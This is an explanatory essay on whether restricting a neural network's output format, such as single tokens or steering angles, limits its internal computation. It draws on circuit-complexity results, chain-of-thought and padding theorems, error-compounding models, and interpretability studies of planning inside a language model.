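# Whether restricting a neural network's output format limits its internal computation

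## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a text or a photograph, into an output by putting numbers through many stages of simple arithmetic. Engineers choose the stages and the kind of output. Training on examples then adjusts the weights, which are the millions or billions of numbers that the arithmetic uses. The *output format* of a network is the set of things it can emit, or that its users allow it to emit, such as single words, steering angles or chess moves. Its *internal computation* is everything it calculates between input and output, even if no one could infer it from the output. Many people infer a limit on the computation from a limit on the format. They reason that if a program only ever emits the next word, then guessing words is all that happens inside it.

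A language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, emits one *token* each time it runs. A token is a word or a piece of a word, so "unhelpful" might come out as "un", "help" and "ful". Software adds the token to the end of the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. A driving network, such as Nvidia's PilotNet, emits a single number for the steering for each camera frame it receives.

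The two limits differ in how the output affects later input. The language model emits one token per run, but it may run thousands of times on one problem, and it receives every token it has emitted as input. The driving network's steering angle affects its later input only by turning the car, which slightly changes the scene in the next frame. A steering angle can't record that the van ahead is signalling, but the stages that produce the angle may still register the van, its signal and the gap beside it. The angle alone isn't enough to tell whether they do.

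### What happens in one run

A *layer* is one stage of a network's computation, which uses its weights to combine a list of numbers into a new list, called a *hidden state*. In a language model, every token has its own hidden state at every layer, typically thousands of numbers long, and a token's state can depend on the states of earlier tokens. A *forward pass* is one run of the input through all the layers, giving one output. A language model makes one forward pass to continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris". A driving network that makes one forward pass per frame, at twenty frames a second, makes 1,200 of them in a minute.

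At the end of the pass a language model turns its last hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one token according to the scores. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, put a number on the squeeze: with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chosen token carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17, bits of information. (One bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question.)

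Nearly all current language models are transformers. As Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, these models keep the hidden states from earlier tokens in memory, so the unwritten part of the computation is not lost. But only layers above the tenth, for example, can read a state from the tenth layer, so that state can never return to the bottom layer for another round of processing.

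*Serial depth* is the number of computing steps that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the one before. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) state that a standard transformer's serial depth between one written token and the next is proportional to its number of layers. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. If he is right, the serial depth available between two tokens has grown fairly little in three years.

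A model can lengthen its chain of computation by writing intermediate tokens and reading them back before it answers. This is called *written reasoning*, or chain of thought. For example, given 17 × 24, a model might write "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68" before "408". Each forward pass has a fixed capacity, and *State over Tokens* (2025) treats the written tokens as the working state that links one pass to the next, however the text reads to a human.

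A *control output* acts directly on a vehicle, a robot or a game. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving network that the company comma.ai runs in a real driver-assistance system. The network's action consists of two numbers, a desired curvature and a desired acceleration. It also predicts lane lines, road edges and the car ahead, but the lane lines and road edges are used only for display, not for steering. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, reserves the name "action-only" for networks that go straight from sensors to low-level actions. Many recent systems output more than low-level actions. For example, Waymo's research model EMMA produces planned trajectories, objects and road map elements, as Understanding AI reports in *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

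To find out what a hidden state contains, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a given fact from that state. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested whether hidden states partway through written reasoning could be used to predict up to eight tokens ahead. The correct token was among the probe's top five predictions more than half the time for each of the next two tokens, and accuracy declined for later ones.

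A probe can detect information that the network never uses. To test for use, researchers perform an *intervention*, in which they change a hidden state and check whether later computation or output changes. For example, to answer where a novel's author was born, a model must first identify the author and then look up the birthplace. It sometimes identifies the author only in its upper layers, with too few layers left for the second step. Tirosh and colleagues cite an experiment by Biran and colleagues (2024) that fed this late hidden state back into an earlier layer and corrected up to 66% of such failures, which shows that the model had the facts it needed in those cases.

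### A one-bit answer to a long question

Suppose the task is to output the parity of a string of ones and zeros, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. The string 10110100 has four ones, so its parity is 0. Changing any single bit makes the parity 1.

A procedure that never read the fifth bit would give the same answer for 10110100 and 10111100, and one of those answers would be wrong. The same is true of every other position, so a procedure that is right on all strings of *n* bits has to read all *n* of them. If its basic step combines two values into one, it needs at least *n* − 1 steps. Some of these can run in parallel, first pairing up the bits and then pairing up the results, but the longest chain still has at least log₂ *n* steps. For a million bits, computing the one bit of output takes at least 999,999 steps, with at least 20 in the longest chain.

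A small output does not by itself mean a small computation. A self-driving system, for example, can turn a very large input into a small output. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, unofficial notes on a talk by Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy, puts the input at 2 billion tokens and the output at two, the next steering and acceleration.

The parity example does not show that any particular network computes parity correctly. Complexity theorists have proved that some kinds of network with a fixed number of layers cannot do so for long enough strings. Writing out intermediate results makes the task much easier. A model allowed to write the running parity of 10110100 produces 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and at each step it only has to combine the last digit it wrote with the next bit of the string.

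Tirosh and colleagues tested transformers on a harder relative of parity. The input gives a starting arrangement of five objects and then a series of shuffles, and the answer is the final arrangement, given as one of 120 possible tokens. A two-layer transformer with eight times the basic training budget solved series of up to six shuffles but did no better than chance at twelve or more. The researchers then added a channel that passes the model's full set of output probabilities from each position to the next. With this channel, a two-layer model solved every length up to sixteen. Both models gave their answer as one token, so the width of the answer cannot explain the difference, but the second model could build each step on the result of the last.

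### Five ways a format could matter

An output format can stop a network from writing down intermediate results and reading them back. If a user allows only "yes" or "no", a result that emerges in the top layer cannot be fed back into the bottom layer. The failures on two-fact questions are an example, as is the difference between a parity model that may write its running total and one that may not.

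A format can also be too narrow to show what the network computed. A driving network might steer three degrees left for both a cyclist and a pothole, though its hidden states could differ completely between the two cases. The format then limits what an observer can learn, because the steering alone doesn't show whether the network distinguishes them.

Changing the output format may also change what a network learns, because training improves its score on the outputs that engineers grade. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) distinguish generating tokens one by one from learning to predict them one by one. Their test is a puzzle on a star-shaped graph, in which the network must list the nodes from the centre to a named endpoint on one of several arms. Only the choice of arm is hard. During training, the network sees the correct path so far before it predicts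 each node, so it can get almost every token right by following the one edge that leads onward. That shortcut leaves little to teach it how to choose the arm, which requires looking ahead. Transformers and Mamba, which has a different architecture, both failed the puzzle. A network that had learned to work backwards from the endpoint could still have output the path one node at a time.

Following a format might use up computation that the task needs. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes asking Claude to say in iambic pentameter who was president in 1880. Claude correctly named Rutherford B. Hayes, but the line did not quite scan. One example can't measure how much computation the format takes from the task, but it shows how a model can have to find an answer and fit it to a format in the same few forward passes.

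The format may instead only hide an ability from the tester. A grading script that accepts only valid JSON, a strict notation for data, will fail a correct answer that lacks a closing bracket. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a subtler case, in which a network has learned a good plan but makes errors while outputting it. Software that checks each step and backtracks might then recover the plan.

Two more terms help distinguish these mechanisms. A network's *capability* is what it can do with the most favourable output format and prompt, as opposed to what it does in one test. A *format effect* is the change in performance caused by the output format alone, with the task, weights and room for reasoning held fixed. By this definition, banning written reasoning does not produce a pure format effect, because it also reduces the room for reasoning. Training a network on a format does not produce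 one either, because training changes the weights.

The distinctions have practical use. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) examines why robots that learn to predict intermediate reasoning as well as actions generalise better than robots that learn actions alone. Earlier work had shown this result but had not explained it. The robots might benefit from reading their reasoning back before they act, or the extra prediction task might teach them more during training. If the second explanation is right, they could skip the reasoning once deployed without performing worse.

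### The argument over "just predicting the next token"

Public debate about this question is mostly about the phrase "next-token predictor". In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), the essayist Scott Alexander argues that the phrase describes the training task, not the mechanism that training produced. He compares training with evolution, which shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, although people think about neither when they do a sum, and a monk can choose celibacy. As a closer parallel, he says that brains learn in large part by predicting the next piece of sense data, yet nobody concludes that people merely predict. He also cites a study of how Claude predicts line breaks, which found an elaborate internal geometry.

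This seems right about training but has less bearing on the output channel. Wang and colleagues kept next-token prediction as the training objective but fed more information back to the model after each token, and performance improved. Two networks can both predict tokens and still differ in how much they can compute between one token and the next.

Piper calls the phrase technically defensible and thoroughly misleading. She typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, an early model trained only to continue text, and it continued the sentence with invented political history. Today's chatbots answer the question because their makers also train them to follow instructions and produce responses that people approve of. A reader commented on her article that this tuning only shifts the distribution of predictions, so every language model remains a next-token predictor at every stage. *What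 Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) makes the same point about GPT-5.1, whose "reasoning" feature also runs on token completion. This correctly describes the output format. Piper's evidence is about what training rewards, and it also compares a small, weak model with much larger ones, so tuning cannot account for the whole difference.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a bolder claim in *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that tokens can encode anything important, just as a long string of ones and zeros can encode a picture of a red flower. They imagine a transcript in which a student questions a physics professor, who thinks silently and then replies. To predict a reply that is new to the world, a model would have to predict the silent thinking behind it, so it would need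 to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. The argument establishes what perfect prediction would require, but not whether an actual model meets that requirement or how much of the professor's silent thinking fits into one forward pass.

On the other side, Wang and colleagues probably make the strongest case that tokens limit computation, because they identify the mechanism. A model must either use tokens to describe its intermediate state or recompute that state at every position. Their models, which feed the whole top hidden state back along with the token, matched or approached standard models trained on roughly 1.5 times as much text. That suggests that feeding back only the token hinders a model's internal computation but hardly prevents it. They also concede that their change carries more information forward but adds no serial depth per generated token.

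*Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* (Jahrens and Martinetz, 2025) makes a stronger claim, that LLMs cannot think. A chatbot asked to pick rock, paper or scissors in secret will report that it has chosen. But its hidden states are a fixed function of the conversation so far, and the random draw that selects a token comes only at the output, so no choice exists until the model writes one down. This reasoning is sound for a secret random choice. The conclusion that LLMs cannot think, however, depends on a definition that counts something as a thought only if the visible input does not determine it. By that definition, working out the parity of a million bits would involve no thought.

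*DriveVLA-W0* (2025) makes the claim most bluntly for driving. It argues that training a large model to map rich sensor data to a few control signals creates a "supervision deficit" that prevents the model from learning rich representations of the world, and that more data of the same kind cannot make up for it. These control signals include waypoints, a short series of future positions, so the argument is not limited to steering angles. The argument is about what the training signal can teach. A network that had learned a rich representation in some other way could still output a steering angle.

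Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, object to the forward pass itself, writing that a system that takes constant time over each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Their example is asking a model whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms. In general, no procedure can guarantee an answer in any fixed time, yet the model takes no longer over a hard theorem than over an easy one. They exclude written reasoning because they consider it a change to the original question. This is a major exclusion, since models now routinely write at length before they answer. For a model that must answer at once, the objection rules out solving every such problem, but it does not settle which problems of limited size can be solved within a fixed number of layers.

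## What is proved about networks that answer at once or token by token

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, describes fairly exactly what a network with a fixed number of layers can compute. Its main tool is the Boolean circuit, an idealised chip in which ones and zeros pass through gates and never loop back. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its single input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so theorists study families of circuits, with one circuit for each length *n*, and ask how size and depth grow with *n*.

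TC0 is the class of yes-or-no problems that such a family can solve with constant depth and a size that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. The gates may have any number of inputs. In other words, these are the problems that a very wide machine can solve in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input.

Parity is one of them. A procedure that combines two bits at a time needs a chain of at least log₂ *n* steps, but majority gates that read all *n* bits at once can compute parity at a depth that doesn't grow with *n*. One row of gates tests whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, at least three and so on. (A majority gate can test for any such threshold if some of its inputs are fixed at 0 or 1.) The next rows pick out exact counts, since "exactly three" means at least three but not at least four. A final OR gate outputs 1 if the count is odd.

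### Why a transformer that answers at once falls inside TC0

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs. For each token, a transformer layer first takes a weighted average of numbers from other positions, which is called attention, and then puts the result through a small calculation that is the same at every position. A circuit of fixed depth can compute either step, though averaging *n* numbers requires majority gates. Joining the circuits for all the layers gives one circuit for the whole network. Its depth does not depend on the length of the input, because the number of layers does not.

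The proof assumes that the network stores each number in a limited number of bits, which may grow in proportion to log *n*. Unlimited precision would make the network more powerful, but no computer has it. If the number of bits stays constant, the network is limited to a smaller class called AC0, whose circuits have no majority gates and cannot compute parity. So whether a fixed-depth transformer can compute the parity of arbitrarily long strings depends on the precision we assume.

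The class NC1, which contains TC0, allows the depth to grow in proportion to log *n* but limits each gate to two inputs. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems in NC1 lie outside TC0. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) lists several tasks that, if this is true, no transformer answering at once can perform for inputs of every length: evaluating a nested logical formula, deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph, and solving a system of linear equations.

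### What written reasoning adds

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed that when a network may write intermediate tokens and read them back, how these limits change depends on how many tokens it may write.

| Intermediate tokens | For an input of 1,000 tokens | What the network can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
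| About log *n* | About 10 | Little or nothing more |
| About *n* | About 1,000 | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading of the input |
| About *n*² | About 1,000,000 | Also whether a path connects two points in a directed graph |
| Any fixed power of *n* | No single figure | Exactly the class P |

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. It is the usual formal stand-in for "feasible to compute".

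The result for P comes from simulating a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer doesn't store the tape. To find the symbol under the machine's head, it adds up the recorded moves, finds the last step at which the head was in the same place, and looks up what the machine wrote there. An ordinary computer can also simulate the transformer, using a number of operations roughly proportional to (*n* + *t*)² for *t* written tokens, so the match with P is exact.

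These constructions use a slightly idealised transformer, in which attention averages evenly over the best-matching positions and each layer can pick out part of a hidden state before rescaling it. The upper limits also hold without these idealisations.

All of these theorems concern networks whose final answer is one bit. Merrill and Sabharwal count a network as successful if it ends on a special "accept" token for the right inputs and not for the others. The networks in the first and last rows of the table both give one-bit answers, but only the one in the last row can put intermediate results through its layers again. A user who demands a bare "yes" or "no", or imposes a strict grammar that leaves no room for working, subjects the model to the limits in the first row.

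### Tracking five balls through a series of swaps

Suppose balls A to E stand in positions 1 to 5, and the task is to say whether ball A ends up where it began. The input is a list of six swaps between positions, made in order: 1 with 3, 3 with 5, 2 with 4, 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and 1 with 5.

Counting, which solved parity, does not work here because the order of the swaps matters. With three balls ABC, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 gives BCA, while the opposite order gives CAB. A network that answers at once can still merge swaps in pairs. For example, "swap 1 and 3, then 3 and 5" amounts to one of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects. The six swaps become three rearrangements, then two, then one, which takes three rounds. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty.

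If each round needs at least one layer, a network with a fixed number of layers cannot handle lists beyond some length. A fixed-depth method might still avoid the rounds, as counting did for parity, but it would put all of NC1 inside TC0, because the mathematician David Barrington proved in 1989 that this problem is as hard as any in NC1. His result applies to five or more objects, and shortcuts may exist for fewer.

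Now suppose the network may write one token per swap, and its vocabulary has a token for each of the 120 arrangements. Starting from ABCDE, it writes CBADE, CBEDA, CDEBA, DCEBA, DCBEA and ACBED. Ball A is back in position 1, so the network then writes "yes".

In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each forward pass handles one swap. Attention works out how many tokens the network has written so far and uses that count to retrieve the next swap from the list. A small calculation then applies the swap to the last arrangement written. The number of layers needed is the same wherever the swap falls in the list.

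Merrill and colleagues show that a less artificial task, following a game of chess, is just as hard as tracking the five balls if the record gives only the starting and destination squares of each move. Standard chess notation also names the piece, which may make the task easier. Likewise, if the balls had different colours and the network received a picture of the final arrangement, it could find ball A without following the swaps.

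### What passes from one step to the next

One token can carry about 17 bits, while a hidden state made of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold up to 65,536 bits. The network may use far less of that capacity, but writing out the full state would take nearly 4,000 tokens.

A single token can record the arrangement of the five balls, since specifying one of 120 arrangements takes only about 7 bits. A task with a large intermediate result, such as a half-filled timetable, would need many tokens per step.

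Later positions also read the stored hidden states of earlier ones. These states add a lot of information but no serial depth, because only higher layers can read a given layer's states. In a 32-layer network, a result that appears at layer 10 can pass through at most 22 more layers, no matter how many positions follow, unless the network emits it in a token. If the network writes 1,000 tokens, it can build a chain of up to 32,000 layers, in which a single token links each pass to the next.

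### Filler tokens give width without depth

Filler tokens, meaningless dots appended to the input, are the clearest example of extra positions without extra depth. The network has all the dots in advance, so it processes them in parallel in one forward pass. It doesn't feed what it computes at one dot into the bottom layer at the next.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that transformers given a number of filler tokens polynomial in the input length solve exactly the problems in TC0. Theorists already knew that such networks could not solve problems outside TC0, so the new result is that they can solve every problem in it.

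The proof uses the extra positions as working space. Suppose the network must decide whether any three of a hundred numbers add up to zero. With a million dots, it can assign each ordered triple to its own dot, check all the triples at once and then combine the results. Without the dots, it has only a hundred positions. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that attention makes about *n*² comparisons, and that it is unclear how a network could fit *n*³ parallel computations into them.

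London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that constant-depth transformers with constant precision can solve strictly more problems with filler tokens than without, if a designer may choose separate weights for each input length. They also trained two-layer transformers on parity, and these learned the task with filler tokens but apparently not without them. Whether full language models can learn to use filler tokens is a separate question that requires experiments.

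Under the usual conjecture, the five-ball swap problem lies outside TC0, so no number of dots that grows as a fixed power of *n* is enough to solve it on long inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a padded transformer can solve problems beyond TC0, including this one, if it runs the same block of layers about log *n* times. It needs no written tokens and still answers with one bit, so a network can gain serial depth without changing its output format. Svete and colleagues found that these results depend on the network's depth and numerical precision, but not on the type of attention or, once each position has enough bits to record its place in the input, on the network's width.

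### Written reasoning compared with latent thoughts

With latent thought, the model receives a whole hidden state back as input instead of a token, so the information it carries between steps isn't limited to what a token can hold. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares the two methods by treating a problem as a network of small calculations, some of which depend on the results of others. Chain of thought works through the calculations one at a time, so the number of tokens grows with the total number of calculations. Latent thought can carry many results at once, so the number of steps grows only with the longest chain of dependencies.

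Merging a million swaps in pairs takes 999,999 calculations in twenty rounds. Xu and Sato's constructions use on the order of a million written tokens or twenty latent steps to do this.

The construction achieves this saving by letting the hidden state grow with the size of the problem. After the first round of merging, the model must carry 500,000 rearrangements, which take about 3.5 million bits. A single hidden state of 65,536 bits could hold fewer than 10,000 of them. A model of fixed size therefore keeps the advantage only while the intermediate results fit in its hidden state.

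Xu and Sato also found an advantage for written reasoning. Software usually picks each token partly at random, and random choices let a model estimate quantities that are too hard to count exactly, such as the number of ways to colour a map so that no neighbouring regions match. The latent model in their comparison is deterministic and cannot do this in general. The advantage seems to come from randomness more than from words, since an engineer could also add random noise to a latent model.

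Noise can also do harm, but Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026) argue in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* that picking a token removes small errors. If a slightly wrong hidden state still gives the top score to "408", the next pass receives exactly "408", without the error. Their theorem on this is close to true by definition, because it covers only errors too small to change the chosen token. Still, it describes a real benefit of a narrow channel, the same benefit that makes digital copies more durable than analogue ones.

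A latent model carries the small error from each step into the next. In Zou and colleagues' formula, the expected squared error after *M* steps is proportional to (1 − *L*^(2*M*)) / (1 − *L*²), where *L* measures how much each step stretches a difference between two states. With *L* = 1.1, the expected squared error after fifty steps is about 66,000 times that of a single step. With *L* = 0.9, it never exceeds 5.3 times that of a single step. Zou and colleagues correctly conclude that errors accumulate even in stable models, but the total soon levels off when *L* is below 1. They connect the formula with experiments in which a trained latent model did worse than written reasoning at arithmetic and better at search.

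### Conjectures, finite inputs and learning

Several of these separations depend on conjectures. According to Merrill and colleagues, no one has proved that any problem in P lies outside TC0. If the two classes were equal, a fixed-depth transformer with enough filler tokens could solve everything that written reasoning of polynomial length can. Hardly anyone expects them to be equal, but the claim that answering at once is weaker depends on the unproved assumption that they differ.

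The theorems also describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, while real models have a maximum input length. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. Even if every token were a swap, merging them in pairs would take eighteen rounds. The theorems therefore don't rule out that a network with several dozen layers could track any list of swaps that fits into its input. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trained transformers on problems of this type and found that some learn a mechanism much like merging in pairs. The models of Tirosh and colleagues, which handled six shuffles but not twelve, had only two layers.

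Any limit on what a network can compute, whatever its weights, also limits what it can learn. But a proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training will find them, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge about their own constructions.

In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) showed video models three identical cups or cards being swapped five times, with a one-in-three chance of guessing right. Gemini-3-Pro scored 34%, and the other models they tested, all from early 2026 or before, were also close to chance. Training a model on final answers alone did not help. Liu and Lee then trained Molmo2, a model that could already track objects in video, to write out the object's path before answering, and its accuracy rose above 90%.

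The paper presents this experiment alongside a proof that tracking five or more identical objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. The proof cannot explain the models' failures, because an input with three objects and five swaps is tiny, and most models already did much worse after a single swap. Some listed swaps that did not match the video, so they failed at perception before any limit on serial depth could matter. The experiment is better evidence that writing out the path makes the task easier to learn during training.

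### A limit at the output

One theorem does concern the output itself. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its last hidden state by a fixed list of weights for that token. Suppose the hidden state is a single number and the vocabulary has three tokens, with weights 1, 2 and 3. The third token scores highest if the number is positive, and the first scores highest if it is negative. The second can never outscore both of the others, even if earlier layers have computed that it is the right answer.

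Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but vocabularies are larger still. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) named this problem after the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) restates the exact condition using a table of the true log-probabilities, with a row for each context and a column for each token. The table's rank is roughly the number of independent patterns in it. If the hidden state has fewer than rank − 1 numbers, the model must give the wrong probabilities in at least one context, whatever its weights.

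This limit on readout applies only to the last multiplication, so a network could compute the right distribution in some other form and be unable to express it. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* accordingly changed only the output stage, mixing several softmaxes instead of using one, and reported large improvements on the standard language-modelling tests of the time. The theorem also does not establish how large the errors are, and slightly wrong probabilities often leave the most likely token unchanged.

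### Do errors compound?

According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a well-known argument in 2023 against the reliability of token-by-token output. He argued that if each token has a probability *e* of being wrong, an answer of *n* tokens is entirely right with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1% and 500 tokens, this probability is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

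The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the error rate per token. The chance of a flawless 500-token answer is 61% at an error rate of 0.1% and 95% at 0.01%. If only 50 of the 500 tokens are decisive and the rest could be worded in many ways, the chance of success is 61% even at an error rate of 1%.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which seems to be true in some tasks. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examined mistakes in long additions, typically of 75-digit numbers, and found that one kind of carrying error in some models fits the formula well, as if each difficult column had the same independent chance of error. In other tasks, a mistake may make further mistakes more likely because it stays in the text that the model reads. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple mathematical model of this, in which the failure rate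 grows by a constant factor at every step. If the rate starts at 0.1% and is multiplied by 1.01 at each step, it reaches 14% by step 500. These numbers are only an illustration, since the paper does not fit its model to data.

The assumption that no error is ever corrected matters even more. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explicitly assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier mistake. *Faith and Fate* (2023) allows for recovery. If each step goes wrong with probability *e*, and a chain that has gone wrong recovers with probability at most *c*, then the chance of being right after many steps tends to at most *c* / (*c* + *e*). If *e* is 1% and the chance of recovery is exactly 10%, the success rate settles at 91%, however long the chain. If the chance of recovery is 1%, it settles at 50%. *Faith and Fate* presents the result as a problem for long chains of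 reasoning, which it is if recovery is rare. But a model that checks and revises its work has a much larger *c* than one that doesn't.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* also argues that errors can't compound uniformly, because sampling several answers and taking the most common one improves accuracy. But this could happen even if errors did compound uniformly. Independent errors would scatter over many wrong answers, so the right one could still be the most common.

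LeCun's formula applies to any long sequence of fallible steps, including latent ones. It describes how often a long computation goes wrong and places no limit on what the network computes in a single pass.

### Steering angles and moves

The theorems concern strings of symbols, so they apply only by inference to a network that controls a car or a robot. A driving network that receives one frame, makes one forward pass and keeps no memory resembles a language model that must answer at once. Its number of layers limits how many sequential steps of computation it can use to choose each steering angle. What it computed from the previous frame can affect the next choice only through the effect of its steering on the car's position.

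How much information a network can store in its surroundings depends on the task. For example, a robot might have to track one of five identical cups while someone shuffles them. Its network receives only the last two frames and outputs a hand movement. If the robot may move during the shuffle, it can keep a finger over the cup and follow it from frame to frame. The finger's position then serves the same purpose as a written token, and it needs to hold only one of five values. If the robot must keep its hand still until the end, the same network cannot determine where the cup went, even though the final gesture is the same.

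A network that drives a car has less freedom to store information in the car's position, since drifting left to remember a cyclist would be bad driving. Some of its earlier decisions do remain visible in the scene, such as a half-finished lane change.

A network with a recurrent state, which it passes from one frame to the next, doesn't depend on the world to carry information between frames. Merrill and colleagues found that a simple recurrent network with one layer learned to track rearrangements of five objects, while transformers with a fixed number of layers did not. At twenty frames a second, a driving network with 30 layers and a state that feeds back into the bottom layer could apply 36,000 layers in sequence in a minute, while still emitting one number per frame.

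But the way the network updates its state matters. Merrill and colleagues proved that S4 and Mamba, which carry a state forward by a restricted linear rule, stay within TC0 when the number of layers is fixed, and that a small change to the rule removes this limit. A transformer that receives the last hundred frames together has a memory of them but gains no serial depth, because it processes them all in the same fixed number of layers.

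## What is found inside language models that emit one token at a time

Theorems set limits on what a transformer can compute in one forward pass, but researchers have to examine a trained model's hidden states to learn what it does within those limits. If a language model only predicted the next word, we would expect those states to contain little that helps with later words. A transformer can prepare for later words, because computation at later positions can use those states.

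In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tested whether models prepare for later tokens while predicting the next one. They distinguished two reasons why a hidden state might help with later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position specifically for later use. The breadcrumbs hypothesis is that information that helps with the present token also happens to help later, as when recognising that a text is a recipe helps to predict both the next word and the tenth word after it.

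When a model predicts a token badly, training normally also adjusts the computation at the earlier positions that fed into the prediction. Wu, Morris and Levine compared ordinary training with training that lacked this adjustment, so that each position learned only from its own prediction. On an artificial task, they found clear evidence of pre-caching, where a model computes information at one position that is useful only for later predictions. On ordinary text, the results better fitted the breadcrumbs hypothesis, which holds that the information computed for the current prediction also happens to help later ones, though pre-caching increased with model size. However, their test measures the average benefit over many tokens, and most words in ordinary text need little preparation, so it could easily miss preparation that matters only at a few positions, such as the end of a rhyming line.

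### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the researchers' employer, Anthropic, writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers initially expected to find that the model improvised, choosing one plausible word after another and searching for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

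The individual numbers in a hidden state rarely have a clear meaning. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement model, which imitates part of the original's computation using 30 million *features*. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as rabbits or words that end in "-it". The researchers then traced which features strengthened which others as the model produced a particular output. Wherever the imitation differed from the original, they added a correction term, which they could not interpret.

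Tracing back from "rabbit" revealed important features on the newline token, before the first word of the second line. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", two possible endings. The "rabbit" features then made that word more likely at the end of the line.

This trace was only a hypothesis about Claude, because it came from the imitation. The researchers tested it by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features in Claude itself and activating a "green" feature from another poem. This changed the final word, but only when they intervened at the newline token.

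The "rabbit" features also affected the words before the rhyme. They promoted features for making comparisons, which led to the word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different transition that suited "habit". This is the strongest evidence of planning in the experiment, because there would be no reason for the earlier words to change if the model chose a rhyme only at the last word.

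Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for instance, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and injecting "rabbit" produced a line about a lone white rabbit's path.

The 70% figure measures how often an implanted word determined the line, not how often the model plans without help. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Perhaps the model improvised the others, or perhaps the replacement model lacked the right features. Across all the topics they studied, their method gave them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts captured only a small part of the mechanism. They present the examples as proof that such mechanisms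 exist, and the evidence supports that claim well.

### Two steps of recall in one forward pass

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The trace contained both a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin, consistent with a memorised link, and a two-step path that went through features for Texas to the state's capital.

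Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged. The model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals. The researchers then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Substitutions required a stronger intervention when the new place was not a US state.

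The model therefore computed an intermediate result and used it without emitting it. The second step depended on the first, so this was a short serial computation inside a single forward pass. The result also fits the finding by Biran and colleagues that models can fail to answer such questions when the first step finishes in too late a layer.

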